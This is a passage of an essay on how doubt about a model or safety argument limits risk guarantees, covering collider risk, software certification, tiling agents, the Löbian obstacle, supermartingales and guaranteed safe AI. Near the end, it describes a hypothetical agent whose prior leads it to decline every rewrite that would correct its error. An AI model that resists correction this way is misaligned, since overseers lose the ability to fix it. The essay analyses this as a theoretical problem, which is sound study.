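Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's argument in *Probing the Improbable*, which raised a risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in a million, has the same form, with a safety argument in place of the world model and a single catastrophe in place of the run of steps. They draw the possibility that the safety argument is flawed as a grey area containing an unknown amount of risk. Beside it is the small risk that the argument itself allows. The grey area matters only when the stated risk is very small. Adding 0.001 percentage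 points to allow for error makes no practical difference to an estimate of 10 per cent, but it doubles an estimate of 0.001 per cent.

Published error rates give some idea of how often careful arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite Cokol and others, who found that journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, and estimated that the rate would be between 0.1 and 1 per cent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In hospitals, where a slip can kill, staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Ord and colleagues infer that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for people who estimate risks. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or copying.

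Modelling errors are harder to count, but they can be large. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the physics, but their model left out lithium-7's contribution, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

None of these rates can be used directly as the $q$ of a safety argument. A rounding error usually doesn't change the conclusion, and more than a third of retractions are for misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Still, these rates make it hard to believe that a long scientific argument has only a one in a billion chance of containing a serious error, and Ord and colleagues need to establish little more than that.

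### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might do so. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, was that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more strangelets. Dar and others (1999) argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time. If those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, forming stars would eventually absorb some of them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From this, Dar and others derived a risk of less than two in a billion per year of operation.

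Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk. To get the chance of disaster, one has to multiply this value for $q$ by the chance that the Earth is destroyed if the argument is flawed, and most flaws would leave the Earth safe.

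The collider had already run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a flaw in the case for its safety. The case relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. But even if they often destroyed planets, every observer would live on one that had survived so far. This supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts can miss an important flaw for years. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw, however, they still put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year. Because the conclusion was still correct, the example supports a high $q$ and also, to some extent, a low $r$.

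The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN rested on more than one argument. Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined whether the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They first argued that any such black hole would decay at once. If it didn't decay, it should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have made equally dangerous black holes long ago. If it did lose its charge, either it would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth within the planet's natural life, or white dwarfs and neutron stars would have shorter lives than astronomers observe. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one is wrong.

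Ord and colleagues still did not think the safety report settled the matter. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance that the whole safety case is flawed is as low as one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues knew of no substantive argument for a figure that low. They admitted that hardly anybody has any idea what the right figure is, and they offered these numbers only as an illustration. They concluded that the risks are larger than the official estimates and that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

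*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same argument to law. One of its examples is a talk in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. The risk from a single event is at least $q$ times $r$, so that product would have to be below $10^{-40}$ too. Even if $q$ were only one in a billion, $r$ would have to be below $10^{-31}$, and it is hard to see what evidence could support such a figure for a world in which the theory is wrong. A judge who hears a probability like Mangano's learns how strongly the theory rules out disaster, but almost nothing about the chance that the theory is wrong.

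### Objections and replies

When a flawed safety argument puts a risk close to zero, the true risk can be far higher than stated but only slightly lower. If the ice model gives a risk of one in a million, the true risk can be at most one in a million lower, but it could be as high as 1. Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, a flaw might mean the true risk is lower than stated, but this objection has little force when the stated risk is already near zero.

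Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for pencils, but for colliders people can still dispute what counts as a plausible mechanism. A physicist might say that strangelets and stable black holes have been studied so thoroughly that they are hardly more plausible threats than the pencil. A critic would answer that a collider is built to produce conditions that physicists do not yet fully understand. The two could agree about $q$ and still disagree about $r$ by many powers of ten.

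The argument also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues point out. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The estimate for the one in a billion report then becomes

$$0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7},$$

which is still a hundred times the report's own figure. Even heavy doubt about their method takes away only a factor of ten.

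Ord and colleagues agree that the chance of a safety argument being flawed can't be reduced to zero, which some people say makes the whole exercise hopeless. But a second, independent argument lowers the risk, since both would have to fail for a disaster to occur. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million. This figure depends on the arguments being independent. Two arguments that both rely on general relativity can both fail if the theory is inadequate for black holes of that size.

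### A flaw that is either there or not

People who discussed self-modifying AI came across the same problem early on. Some worried that if a program rewrote its own code a billion times, with a small, separate chance of corrupting its goals each time, the chance of at least one corruption could approach certainty. One reply was that the failures could not be independent, because the same program approves all the rewrites. The total risk then levels off near the chance that this program has a flaw that spoils some share of them, as in the formula for the floor.

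The same reply pointed out that ten good rewrites in a row are strong evidence against a flaw that would spoil a large share of rewrites, but weak evidence against one that rarely strikes. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that would spoil half of all rewrites, ten good ones reduce that chance to about one in 100,000. If the flaw would spoil one in a thousand, they only reduce it to 0.99 per cent, although such a flaw would be practically certain to strike over a billion rewrites.

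Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that after safety-critical software has run for a period without failures, the worst case for its future reliability is a fault of intermediate frequency. A fault that always caused a failure would have done so on the first day, and one that almost never did would do little harm later. Roughly, after a thousand safe steps, the most worrying flaw for the next step is one that causes a failure about once in a thousand steps.

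### Adding the doubt once

Those who like to add up guarantees have an answer to all this, which is to put the doubt about the model into the sum as one more term. In every run that fails, either the model was wrong, or it was right and at least one step failed anyway. The union bound covers these events like any others. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the checker's limit for step $t$, then

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le q + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T.$$

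For the lake, this gives 1 per cent plus 0.1 per cent, or 1.1 per cent, which is almost exactly the true risk. The 1 per cent is added only once because the lake is either salt or fresh for the whole crossing. Adding it for every step would give a total of more than 1,000 per cent.

Another advantage of the repaired sum is that it does not need $r$. It assumes the worst case, in which every run with a wrong model fails, so it still holds if a hostile proposer steers the robot towards the patches where the model is most mistaken.

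Some software engineers have long reasoned in this way about programs that may be free of faults. A fault-free program never fails, however long it runs, so the chance that a program survives any period of use is at least the chance that it has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that must handle 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime. To be 90 per cent sure that it never fails, engineers could show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Or they could show that there is a 90 per cent chance that it has no faults at all, and this second claim would hold just as well for a million demands. If a faulty program fails on each demand with probability $r$, the chance of surviving $T$ demands is

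$$(1-q) + q(1-r)^T,$$

where $q$ is the chance of a fault. Subtracting this from 1 gives the risk floor.

To use the repaired sum, the engineers need a value for $q$, and the checker can't provide one because all its calculations assume that the model is right. Here "right" has to mean good enough for every limit in the sum to hold over the whole crossing. A sample of fresh water from the near shore would not establish this if a salt spring feeds the far side. If the model rests on several assumptions, say about the salt, the thermometer and the robot's weight, the engineers can estimate the chance that each one is false and add these chances to get an upper limit on $q$. But they can only do this for assumptions they know they are making.

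Once $q$ is in the sum, it may leave no room for anything else. If the engineers will accept a total risk of 1 per cent and the chance of salt is already 1 per cent, no set of per-step limits can meet the target. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, find the same problem in the certification of critical systems. Take a system for which the engineers claim at most one failure in a billion uses, and suppose they are 99 per cent confident of that claim. If the true rate could be as high as one in a thousand when the claim is wrong, the limit on the risk of the next use is

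$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5}.$$

This risk is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. Proving an even lower failure rate with the same confidence would barely reduce the risk during early use.

The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, in the early 1990s, shows that it can be unclear in practice how to treat such doubt. The reactor's main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A wider review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted the new figure. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues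 (2011) ask what this acceptance meant and, if the assessors were, say, 99 per cent confident in the new figure, how they should have treated the remaining 1 per cent of doubt.

If nobody can say how bad the system might be in that remaining case, the cautious assumption is that it always fails. The chance of failure on a demand could then be as high as 1.1 per cent, eleven times the accepted figure. Bishop and colleagues describe a common workaround, in which engineers gather evidence for a much stronger claim, such as one failure in 100,000, but claim only one in 1,000. Under the same cautious assumption, this works only if confidence in the stronger claim is just over 99.9 per cent. At 99 per cent, the doubt alone adds ten times as much risk as the engineers want to claim. Later tests of the Sizewell software did support the figure of one in 1,000 with high confidence, but the reactor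 had already been licensed.

It therefore helps to know something about $r$. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that users or regulators would accept a bare claim that an aircraft's software is probably free of faults. Few people would want to board an aircraft if its software had a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault that might bring down one flight in a hundred. Yet one could argue that 90 per cent confidence that no dangerous fault exists is enough to meet the rule that catastrophic failures should not be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. Strigini (2025) gives a similar example in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. If 90 per cent of newly certified airliner types have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the rest have a one in 100 chance, a passenger on a new type faces a risk of about one in 1,000.

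Strigini's remedy is a backup claim, a weaker limit that would hold even if the main one were wrong. If engineers could show that the bad 10 per cent of airliners still crash at most once in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would drop to about one in 100,000. For the robot, a backup claim might be that even salt ice of the thickness it requires would break at most once in 100,000 steps. That would lower the minimum risk from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, as in the last row of the table. The backup claim might also be wrong. If there were a one in ten chance of that, and salt ice then broke as often as the engineers first feared, the minimum risk would be about 0.11 per cent, mostly because of the doubt about the backup.

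## The view that one shared foundation is safer than many separate risks

The repaired sum includes the doubt about the model only once, however long the run is, while the total of the per-step limits grows with each step. For a long enough run, designers might therefore do better to remove the risk from the individual steps and rest everything on one foundation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post about AI systems that rewrite their own code. The post introduced a draft paper on agents that approve successors much like themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

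### A billion rewrites

Yudkowsky imagined a system that goes through a billion rewrites. He wanted no significant part of its total chance of catastrophe to be "conditionally independent" on each rewrite. A conditionally independent risk is a new chance of failure at every rewrite, even if the foundations are sound and all the earlier rewrites went well.

If each rewrite has such a chance of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure is

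$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^9} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

Compare this with a system whose only risk is a 1 per cent chance that its foundation is flawed.

| Number of rewrites | Separate risks of one in a billion | One shared risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | at most 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | at most 1% |
| 10 million | 1.0% | at most 1% |
| 1 billion | 63% | at most 1% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | at most 1% |

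With these figures, the shared risk becomes the better choice at about ten million steps. For a robot that takes only 1,000 steps, tiny separate risks would be far safer. The argument applies to very long runs, and it gives no reason to think the shared risk is 1 per cent rather than 30.

Designers rarely have to choose between a shared risk and separate ones, though. A system with separate risks also relies on some model of the world, so it faces both kinds, and after a billion rewrites its total risk is about 64 per cent. Removing the separate risks would reduce that to 1 per cent.

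Using a single program to approve every rewrite doesn't automatically remove the separate risks. If the program tests each rewrite on a random sample of problems and accepts it when the average score rises, each sample could miss something harmful, so the system takes a new risk each time even though the program never changes. The argument also assumes that failures last. Yudkowsky was most concerned about damage to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals, because a system with altered goals may not try to restore the old ones. Such damage may therefore last unless a later version detects the error and repairs it.

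### Why proofs suit this aim

Engineers would struggle to show by testing that each rewrite is safe enough. For a billion rewrites to carry a total failure risk of no more than 1 per cent, each can have at most a one in 100 billion chance of failing. If $N$ trials without a failure support an upper limit of about $3/N$ on the chance of failure, engineers would need about 300 billion such trials for each rewrite.

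Proofs don't wear out in this way. The rules of logic lead from true statements only to true statements, so if the axioms are true, the billionth conclusion is as certain as the first. Yudkowsky put it that proofs are as strong as their axioms. If $A$ is the event that all the axioms are true, then

$$P(\text{some conclusion is false}) \le P(\text{not } A) + P(\text{the checker makes a mistake}),$$

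and the first term is the same for ten conclusions as for a billion.

The second term can still grow, since computers occasionally make errors. Yudkowsky suggested in the discussion that engineers could address this by proving that the code works even if any one instruction goes wrong. If a program has a million instructions, each with an independent $10^{-15}$ chance of going wrong in a run, the chance of at least one error per run is about one in a billion, and over a billion runs it is again about 63 per cent. The chance of two errors in the same run is only about $5 \times 10^{-19}$, or one in two billion over all the runs. But this protection is a form of backup, so a power surge that corrupts many instructions at once would defeat it.

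Yudkowsky thought something like proof might suit certain kinds of rewrite at an early stage, when the changes happen inside a computer chip, which behaves almost exactly as described. But he also wrote that the formalism was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The world outside the chip is also hard to exclude, because in Fallenstein and Soares's design even a proof about a rewrite relies on the agent's model of its environment.

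### The Löbian obstacle

In a chain of rewrites, each version also needs grounds for trusting the next. The agent can't work out everything its successor will do, especially if the successor is smarter. It has to argue from the successor's design: the successor will take either its default action or an action it has proved to be at least as good, and whatever it proves is true.

Write $\Box_L\varphi$ for the claim that the formal theory $L$ proves the statement $\varphi$. To complete the argument, the agent needs to be able to use

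$$\Box_L\varphi \rightarrow \varphi,$$

which says that if $L$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. The designers believed something like this when they built the agent. The trouble starts if the agent reasons in $L$ too.

Let $\varphi$ be the statement $0=1$. The formula then means that $L$ never proves $0=1$, so $L$ is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a theory of this strength can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem is more general. If $L$ proves $\Box_L\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, it also proves $\varphi$. Suppose an agent could prove, for every action, that if $L$ proves the action is at least as good as the default, then it is. The agent could then also prove that every action is at least as good as the default. The default would have to be the worst policy, and the checker would approve any action.

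This is the Löbian obstacle. If the designers leave the formula out and use plain ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), the foundation is as sound as before, but the agent can't use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite. The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system is inconsistent, the machine might approve any policy, including by luck the best one, so it can't prove that a given rewrite is better than carrying on.

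Too much self-trust also causes problems, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't mind when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. Each later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. The versions share a faulty principle of reasoning rather than a false belief about the world, and it leads all of them to wait. An agent that uses ZFC presses the button because it can't prove that waiting is safe.

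### Theories that go down and theories that go up

One way around the obstacle is to give the agent a sequence of theories. Let $L_0$ be ZFC, and let $L_{n+1}$ be $L_n$ plus the axiom that whatever $L_n$ proves is true. An agent that starts with $L_7$ can approve a successor that uses $L_6$, which can approve one that uses $L_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses $L_0$ and can't approve another successor this way.

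The designers could start with $L_n$ for $n$ equal to a billion without making the foundation a billion times riskier. If everything that ZFC proves is true, then the axiom added in $L_1$ is true, so everything that $L_1$ proves is true, and the same reasoning applies to each later theory up to $L_n$. To show that the theories are consistent, Fallenstein and Soares need only one assumption beyond ZFC, which is that a certain very large infinite set exists.

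A reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked why the institute didn't settle for a large supply of self-trust. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that such approaches help "in a sense", but that they only treat the symptom. His colleagues wanted to know why their best models of reasoning couldn't handle self-reference. That is a fair reason for more research, but the reviewer's suggestion seems to answer the logical part of the problem for someone who only needs a billion rewrites.

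Fallenstein found a sequence that doesn't run out. It is an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true things, in which

$$L_n \text{ proves } \big(\Box_{L_{n+1}}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi\big)$$

for a limited class of statements. The numbers now go up, so the agent can go on rewriting itself indefinitely. The statements have to say that something holds at every time, where a computer could check any particular time. "Up to time $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world", asserted for all $\ell$, is an example if the environment is computable.

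Fallenstein and Soares turn a comparison of expected utilities over an endless future into a statement of this kind by giving later rewards less and less weight, so that the weights have a finite sum. An action is then at least as good as the default if, for every pair of times $m$ and $m'$, the action's weighted rewards up to $m$, plus the most weighted reward that could still come after $m$, are at least the default's weighted rewards up to $m'$. A computer can check each inequality if the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable.

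Whether any of this matters for realistic AI is disputed. Another reviewer expected few problems for systems that judge their own reliability by the kind of evidence people use. Soares largely agreed, noting that humans more or less manage to trust themselves. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one system designed to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

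### A supermartingale

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, agreed with the aim but doubted that it required proofs. He would first try a supermartingale, a random process that "manages to correlate all of its failures with each other". Any step towards failure has to be balanced, in probability, by a step away from it.

Let $X_t$ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the system is to failure at time $t$. If the system fails, $X_t$ becomes 1 and stays there. The process is a supermartingale if, whatever has happened so far, the average next value is no higher than the present one:

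$$E[X_{t+1} \mid \text{history up to } t] \le X_t.$$

It follows that

$$P(\text{the system ever fails}) \le X_0.$$

To prove this, apply the condition one step at a time. The average of $X_1$ is at most $X_0$, the average of $X_2$ is at most the average of $X_1$, and so on, so $E[X_T] \le X_0$ for every horizon $T$. If the system has failed by time $T$, then $X_T = 1$, and otherwise $X_T$ is at least 0. Hence

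$$P(\text{failure by time } T) \le E[X_T] \le X_0.$$

The right side doesn't depend on $T$, so the limit also holds for a run that never ends.

For example, suppose $X_0$ is 1/128 and at each step $X_t$ either doubles or drops to zero for good, with equal chances. The process moves towards failure half the time, but reaching 1 takes seven doublings in a row, which has a chance of 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent.

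Fallenstein joined the discussion with a grander example. An intergalactic civilisation controls a share $Y_t$ of the universe's resources, and if the share ever falls to zero it stays there. Suppose the civilisation finds a strategy under which its expected share at the next step is always at least its present share. Since $Y_t$ is never more than 1,

$$P(Y_t > 0) \ge E[Y_t] \ge Y_0.$$

A civilisation that starts with 90 per cent of the resources therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of never running out. Steinhardt noted that this version, where the average cannot fall, is technically a submartingale. Setting $X_t = 1 - Y_t$ turns it into a supermartingale.

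For an AI system, some measure of its quality would have to replace resources. Fallenstein didn't know what that measure could be, and suspected that the proposal only restated the goal of having a good chance of never failing. To make this suspicion precise, let $X_t$ be the chance that the system will ever fail, given everything that has happened so far. Its current value always equals the average of its possible values at the next step, so $X_t$ satisfies the supermartingale condition whatever the system does. The theorem then bounds the chance of failing only by itself. A supermartingale is useful if someone can check the condition for a single step without already knowing the risk of the whole run.

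Steinhardt thought the restatement was valuable because it suggests a rule for choosing actions. The designers would write a function that combines the present danger with what the system knows, and allow only actions that don't raise the function's expected value. The system could then take a risk if it expected to learn something that would lower later risks by at least as much.

The robot could use such a rule with its estimated chance of falling in, which is 1.1 per cent if it sets out straight across the lake. Suppose it could first go to a spot where it can drill for a sample, with a 0.1 per cent chance of falling in on the way. If the sample is fresh, which has a 99 per cent chance, the rest of the crossing carries a risk of 0.1 per cent. If it is salt, the robot turns back, at a risk of 5 per cent. The average risk after choosing the detour is

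$$0.001 + 0.999\,(0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.05) \approx 0.0025,$$

or about 0.25 per cent, so the rule allows it. If getting to the drilling spot carried a 2 per cent risk, the rule would forbid it, whatever the sample might reveal.

### Where the base guarantees would come from

Yudkowsky could imagine proving things about a successor's algorithms, but he didn't see where a martingale's basic statistical guarantees would come from. He argued that tests could supply them only if later cases were independent draws from the same distribution as the test cases, since any change of context would break the guarantees. Steinhardt replied that not all statistical tests need this assumption.

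Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed about how much testing could show. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could establish a failure chance of $10^{-100}$ without something like $10^{100}$ trials. Steinhardt answered that statistics can give that much confidence in some claims, for instance that two averages differ by at most 0.01. He was right about such claims. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 4.6 million independent pairs are enough to estimate the difference to within 0.01, with a chance of error of at most $10^{-100}$. But an estimate of the average is too rough to rule out rare disasters. Even if two programs' average scores differ by less than 0.01, one could cause a disaster once in a thousand uses while the other does not. To rule that out, engineers would need either many more trials or some knowledge of how the program works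 that links disasters to something easier to measure.

Yudkowsky said he would accept a risk of $10^{-100}$ per rewrite from statistical methods if their assumptions were true, but he expected the "true assumptions" to be the difficulty. His case against testing was good, but proofs also need true assumptions. Proofs have the advantage mainly for computer code, because engineers can write down assumptions about code that are almost exactly true.

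Another commenter pointed out that per-step risks don't have to be negligible if they shrink fast enough. Risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to about 1.1 per cent, however many steps there are. Let $h_t$ be the chance of failing at step $t$ if the system has survived until then, and assume that no single $h_t$ is 1. The system has some chance of never failing exactly when the infinite sum $h_1 + h_2 + \dots$ is finite. If $h_t$ is 1 per cent divided by $t$, it shrinks towards zero, but too slowly: the total risk is about 19 per cent over a billion steps and keeps growing towards certainty. If $h_t$ is 1 per cent divided by $t^2$, the total risk never exceeds 1.65 per cent.

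Someone asked how the risks could fall that way if they were independent, and doubted that outside help would arrive in time to reduce them. The commenter offered the comparison of the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time but now grows fairly reliably. A shared flaw explains the decline better. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the approving program has a flaw that spoils half of all rewrites, the risk is 0.5 per cent at the first rewrite. Each success makes the flaw less likely, so the risk falls to about 0.25 per cent at the second rewrite and 0.13 per cent at the third, and the risks over all rewrites add up to 1 per cent. These risks are not independent, because they all come from the same possible flaw.

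### What a wrong model does to the proofs and the supermartingale

A supermartingale depends on a model just as the robot's proofs do, because someone has to calculate its averages from a probability distribution. Steinhardt asked for a distribution that the designers have reason to think is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 1 per cent chance happen about 1 per cent of the time. If $q$ is the chance that the axioms or the distribution are wrong, then a supermartingale that starts at $X_0$ guarantees only that

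$$P(\text{failure}) \le q + X_0.$$

A perfect proof of safety is the case $X_0 = 0$. The risk floor remains with either method, because neither limits what happens when the model is wrong. On the salt lake, the robot's calculated averages would still satisfy the supermartingale condition, just as its proofs would still be valid.

Small errors also matter more for the supermartingale as the run gets longer. Suppose that the distribution is slightly off and that $X_t$ in fact rises by up to $\delta$ per step on average. The proof of the bound then gives only

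$$P(\text{failure by time } T) \le X_0 + \delta T.$$

An error of one in a billion per step is enough to make this bound useless over a billion steps. For the errors to add no more than 1 per cent to the total, the calculated averages would have to be accurate to within one part in 100 billion, and no model of ice is that accurate.

This is a serious problem for the idea that a shared risk stays the same however long the run is. The designers do count $q$ only once, but $q$ is the chance that the model isn't good enough for the whole run, and the standard of "good enough" can rise with every step they add. A model might have a 99 per cent chance of being accurate enough for 1,000 steps and almost no chance of being accurate enough for a billion. Yudkowsky's argument largely avoids this problem when the axioms describe a computer program, because an instruction either does what its description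 says or it doesn't, but the argument is much weaker when the axioms describe a lake.

### Expected-utility agents that trust themselves

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later self.

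Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it judges actions by its prior $p$, the beliefs it held before observing anything. UDT 1.0 chooses the response to each observation separately, while the later UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy $\pi$, with a response to every possible observation, to maximise the expected utility $E_p(u \mid \pi)$.

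The theorem follows almost immediately for UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends on how an agent behaves and not on how it is built or thinks. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without it. The two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, so the agent never has to trust decisions it will make later. They want results that respect what they call the Vingean Principle, under which an agent should be able to trust a later self whose actions it can't predict.

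UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it might then do better by rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues therefore assume such traps away. Their main theorem says that for any self-modifying action $a_m$ available after observation $o$,

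$$E_p(u \mid o \mapsto a_m) \le \max_{a}\, E_p(u \mid o \mapsto a),$$

where $o \mapsto a$ means that the agent responds to $o$ with $a$, and the maximum is over actions that don't modify the agent.

The agent doesn't need to know what it will do later, only that it will follow UDT 1.0. But the theorem has other strong conditions. A self-modification may change only one response, and it may not force further modifications. The agent must also rate its own best choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew which choice that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and say it almost violates the Vingean Principle.

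Every expectation in these theorems uses the same prior $p$ for earlier and later decisions, and Demski and colleagues say that $p$ represents the agent's subjective beliefs, not objective facts. The theorems therefore show that the agent's own beliefs give it no reason to change how it decides. If the robot's prior gives salt lakes no weight at all, and someone offers it a rewrite that would add a salt test but use a little battery power, the robot estimates that the rewrite can only do harm. It declines, and it would decline again at every later step. The theorem could hold even on a salt lake, where the robot's refusal to change would help preserve its error. If the prior gave salt a weight of one in fifty, the best policy might already include the test, and the robot wouldn't need the rewrite.

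An unsigned and undated note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to relax the chess-move condition. If the agent's estimate of its own best choice is too low by up to $\varepsilon$, a self-modifying action can look better than the alternatives by at most $\varepsilon$. The note argues that under certain conditions this gap shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. But the average can go to zero even if the gap stays large at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The agent might then prefer to rewrite itself on nine occasions in the first billion steps, and a single bad rewrite could be enough to make it unsafe.

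## The view that each step should be checked against many models

A robot whose prior gives salt no weight makes the same mistake at every step. Its engineers could guard against this by requiring each step to be safe under several models of the ice. For example, they could keep the fresh-water formula, add one for salt ice, and have the checker approve a step only if both formulas put the chance of a break at one in a million or less. The robot would then cross salt lakes as safely as fresh ones, although it would have to stop and look for thicker ice more often.

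### How a set of models lowers the minimum risk

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of models, and let $\varepsilon_t$ now stand for the highest chance of failure that any model in the set gives for step $t$. If the true model is somewhere in the set, its own figure can't be higher than $\varepsilon_t$, so the union bound gives

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le P(\text{true model not in } \mathcal{M}) + \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T.$$

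This is the repaired sum with a smaller doubt, because the doubt is now the chance that every model in the set is wrong, not just one particular model. Suppose the engineers assign a probability of 99 per cent to fresh water, 0.9 per cent to salt water, and 0.1 per cent to everything else, including ice that a current has hollowed out from below. The limit for 1,000 steps is then 1.1 per cent with the fresh-water model alone and 0.2 per cent with both models.

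Adding a model can only make the checker stricter, because each step has one more test to pass. A set that modeled every imaginable lake would include one where the next patch always breaks, so the robot would never move. The engineers therefore need a set that is wide enough to include a model that matches the real lake but narrow enough to let the robot move.

Designers can use data to choose the set of models. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use past observations to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$, then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. With confidence of at least $1-\beta$, the policy does at least as well in reality as in that worst case. Here $\beta$ corresponds to the risk floor, and designers can lower it by widening the region.

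But $\beta$ covers only the errors that come from having too little data of the right kind. If the engineers load 300 patches of ice and none breaks, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of such patches would break. If all 300 patches were on fresh-water lakes, that confidence region provides no information about ice on a salt lake, and testing 30,000 more patches from the same lakes would only narrow it.

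### Guaranteed safe AI and its world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the proposal for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, allows this remedy because its world model may be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. The world model should cover every potential future effect that matters to the safety specification. If feasible, it should also overapproximate these effects conservatively, which means allowing everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't.

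The robot's engineers could build one without predicting the strength of the ice. They would assume only that it lies between 0.1 and 3.0 megapascals, which spans the measured ranges for both kinds of ice. A step that is safe at every strength in that range is safe on either kind of lake, so nobody has to find out which kind it is. The load that a sheet of ice can bear rises roughly with its strength times the square of its thickness. The weakest sea ice is half as strong as the weakest fresh-water ice, so the robot would need ice about 1.4 times as thick as the most cautious fresh-water model requires, which seems reasonable.

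The equivalent is harder to see for an AI system that advises governments or designs drugs. A sceptic could say that any model loose enough to cover everything such a system might cause would forbid nearly every action, while a tighter model might be false. The proposal's partial answer is that the world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting. This works well for a narrow task, such as checking that a robot won't fall through ice, where the model can leave out fish prices. But the guarantee doesn't cover the choice of which details matter. Someone has to make that choice before any proof begins, and could leave out something important, as the engineers who used the fresh-water formula did, presumably because they thought salt didn't matter.

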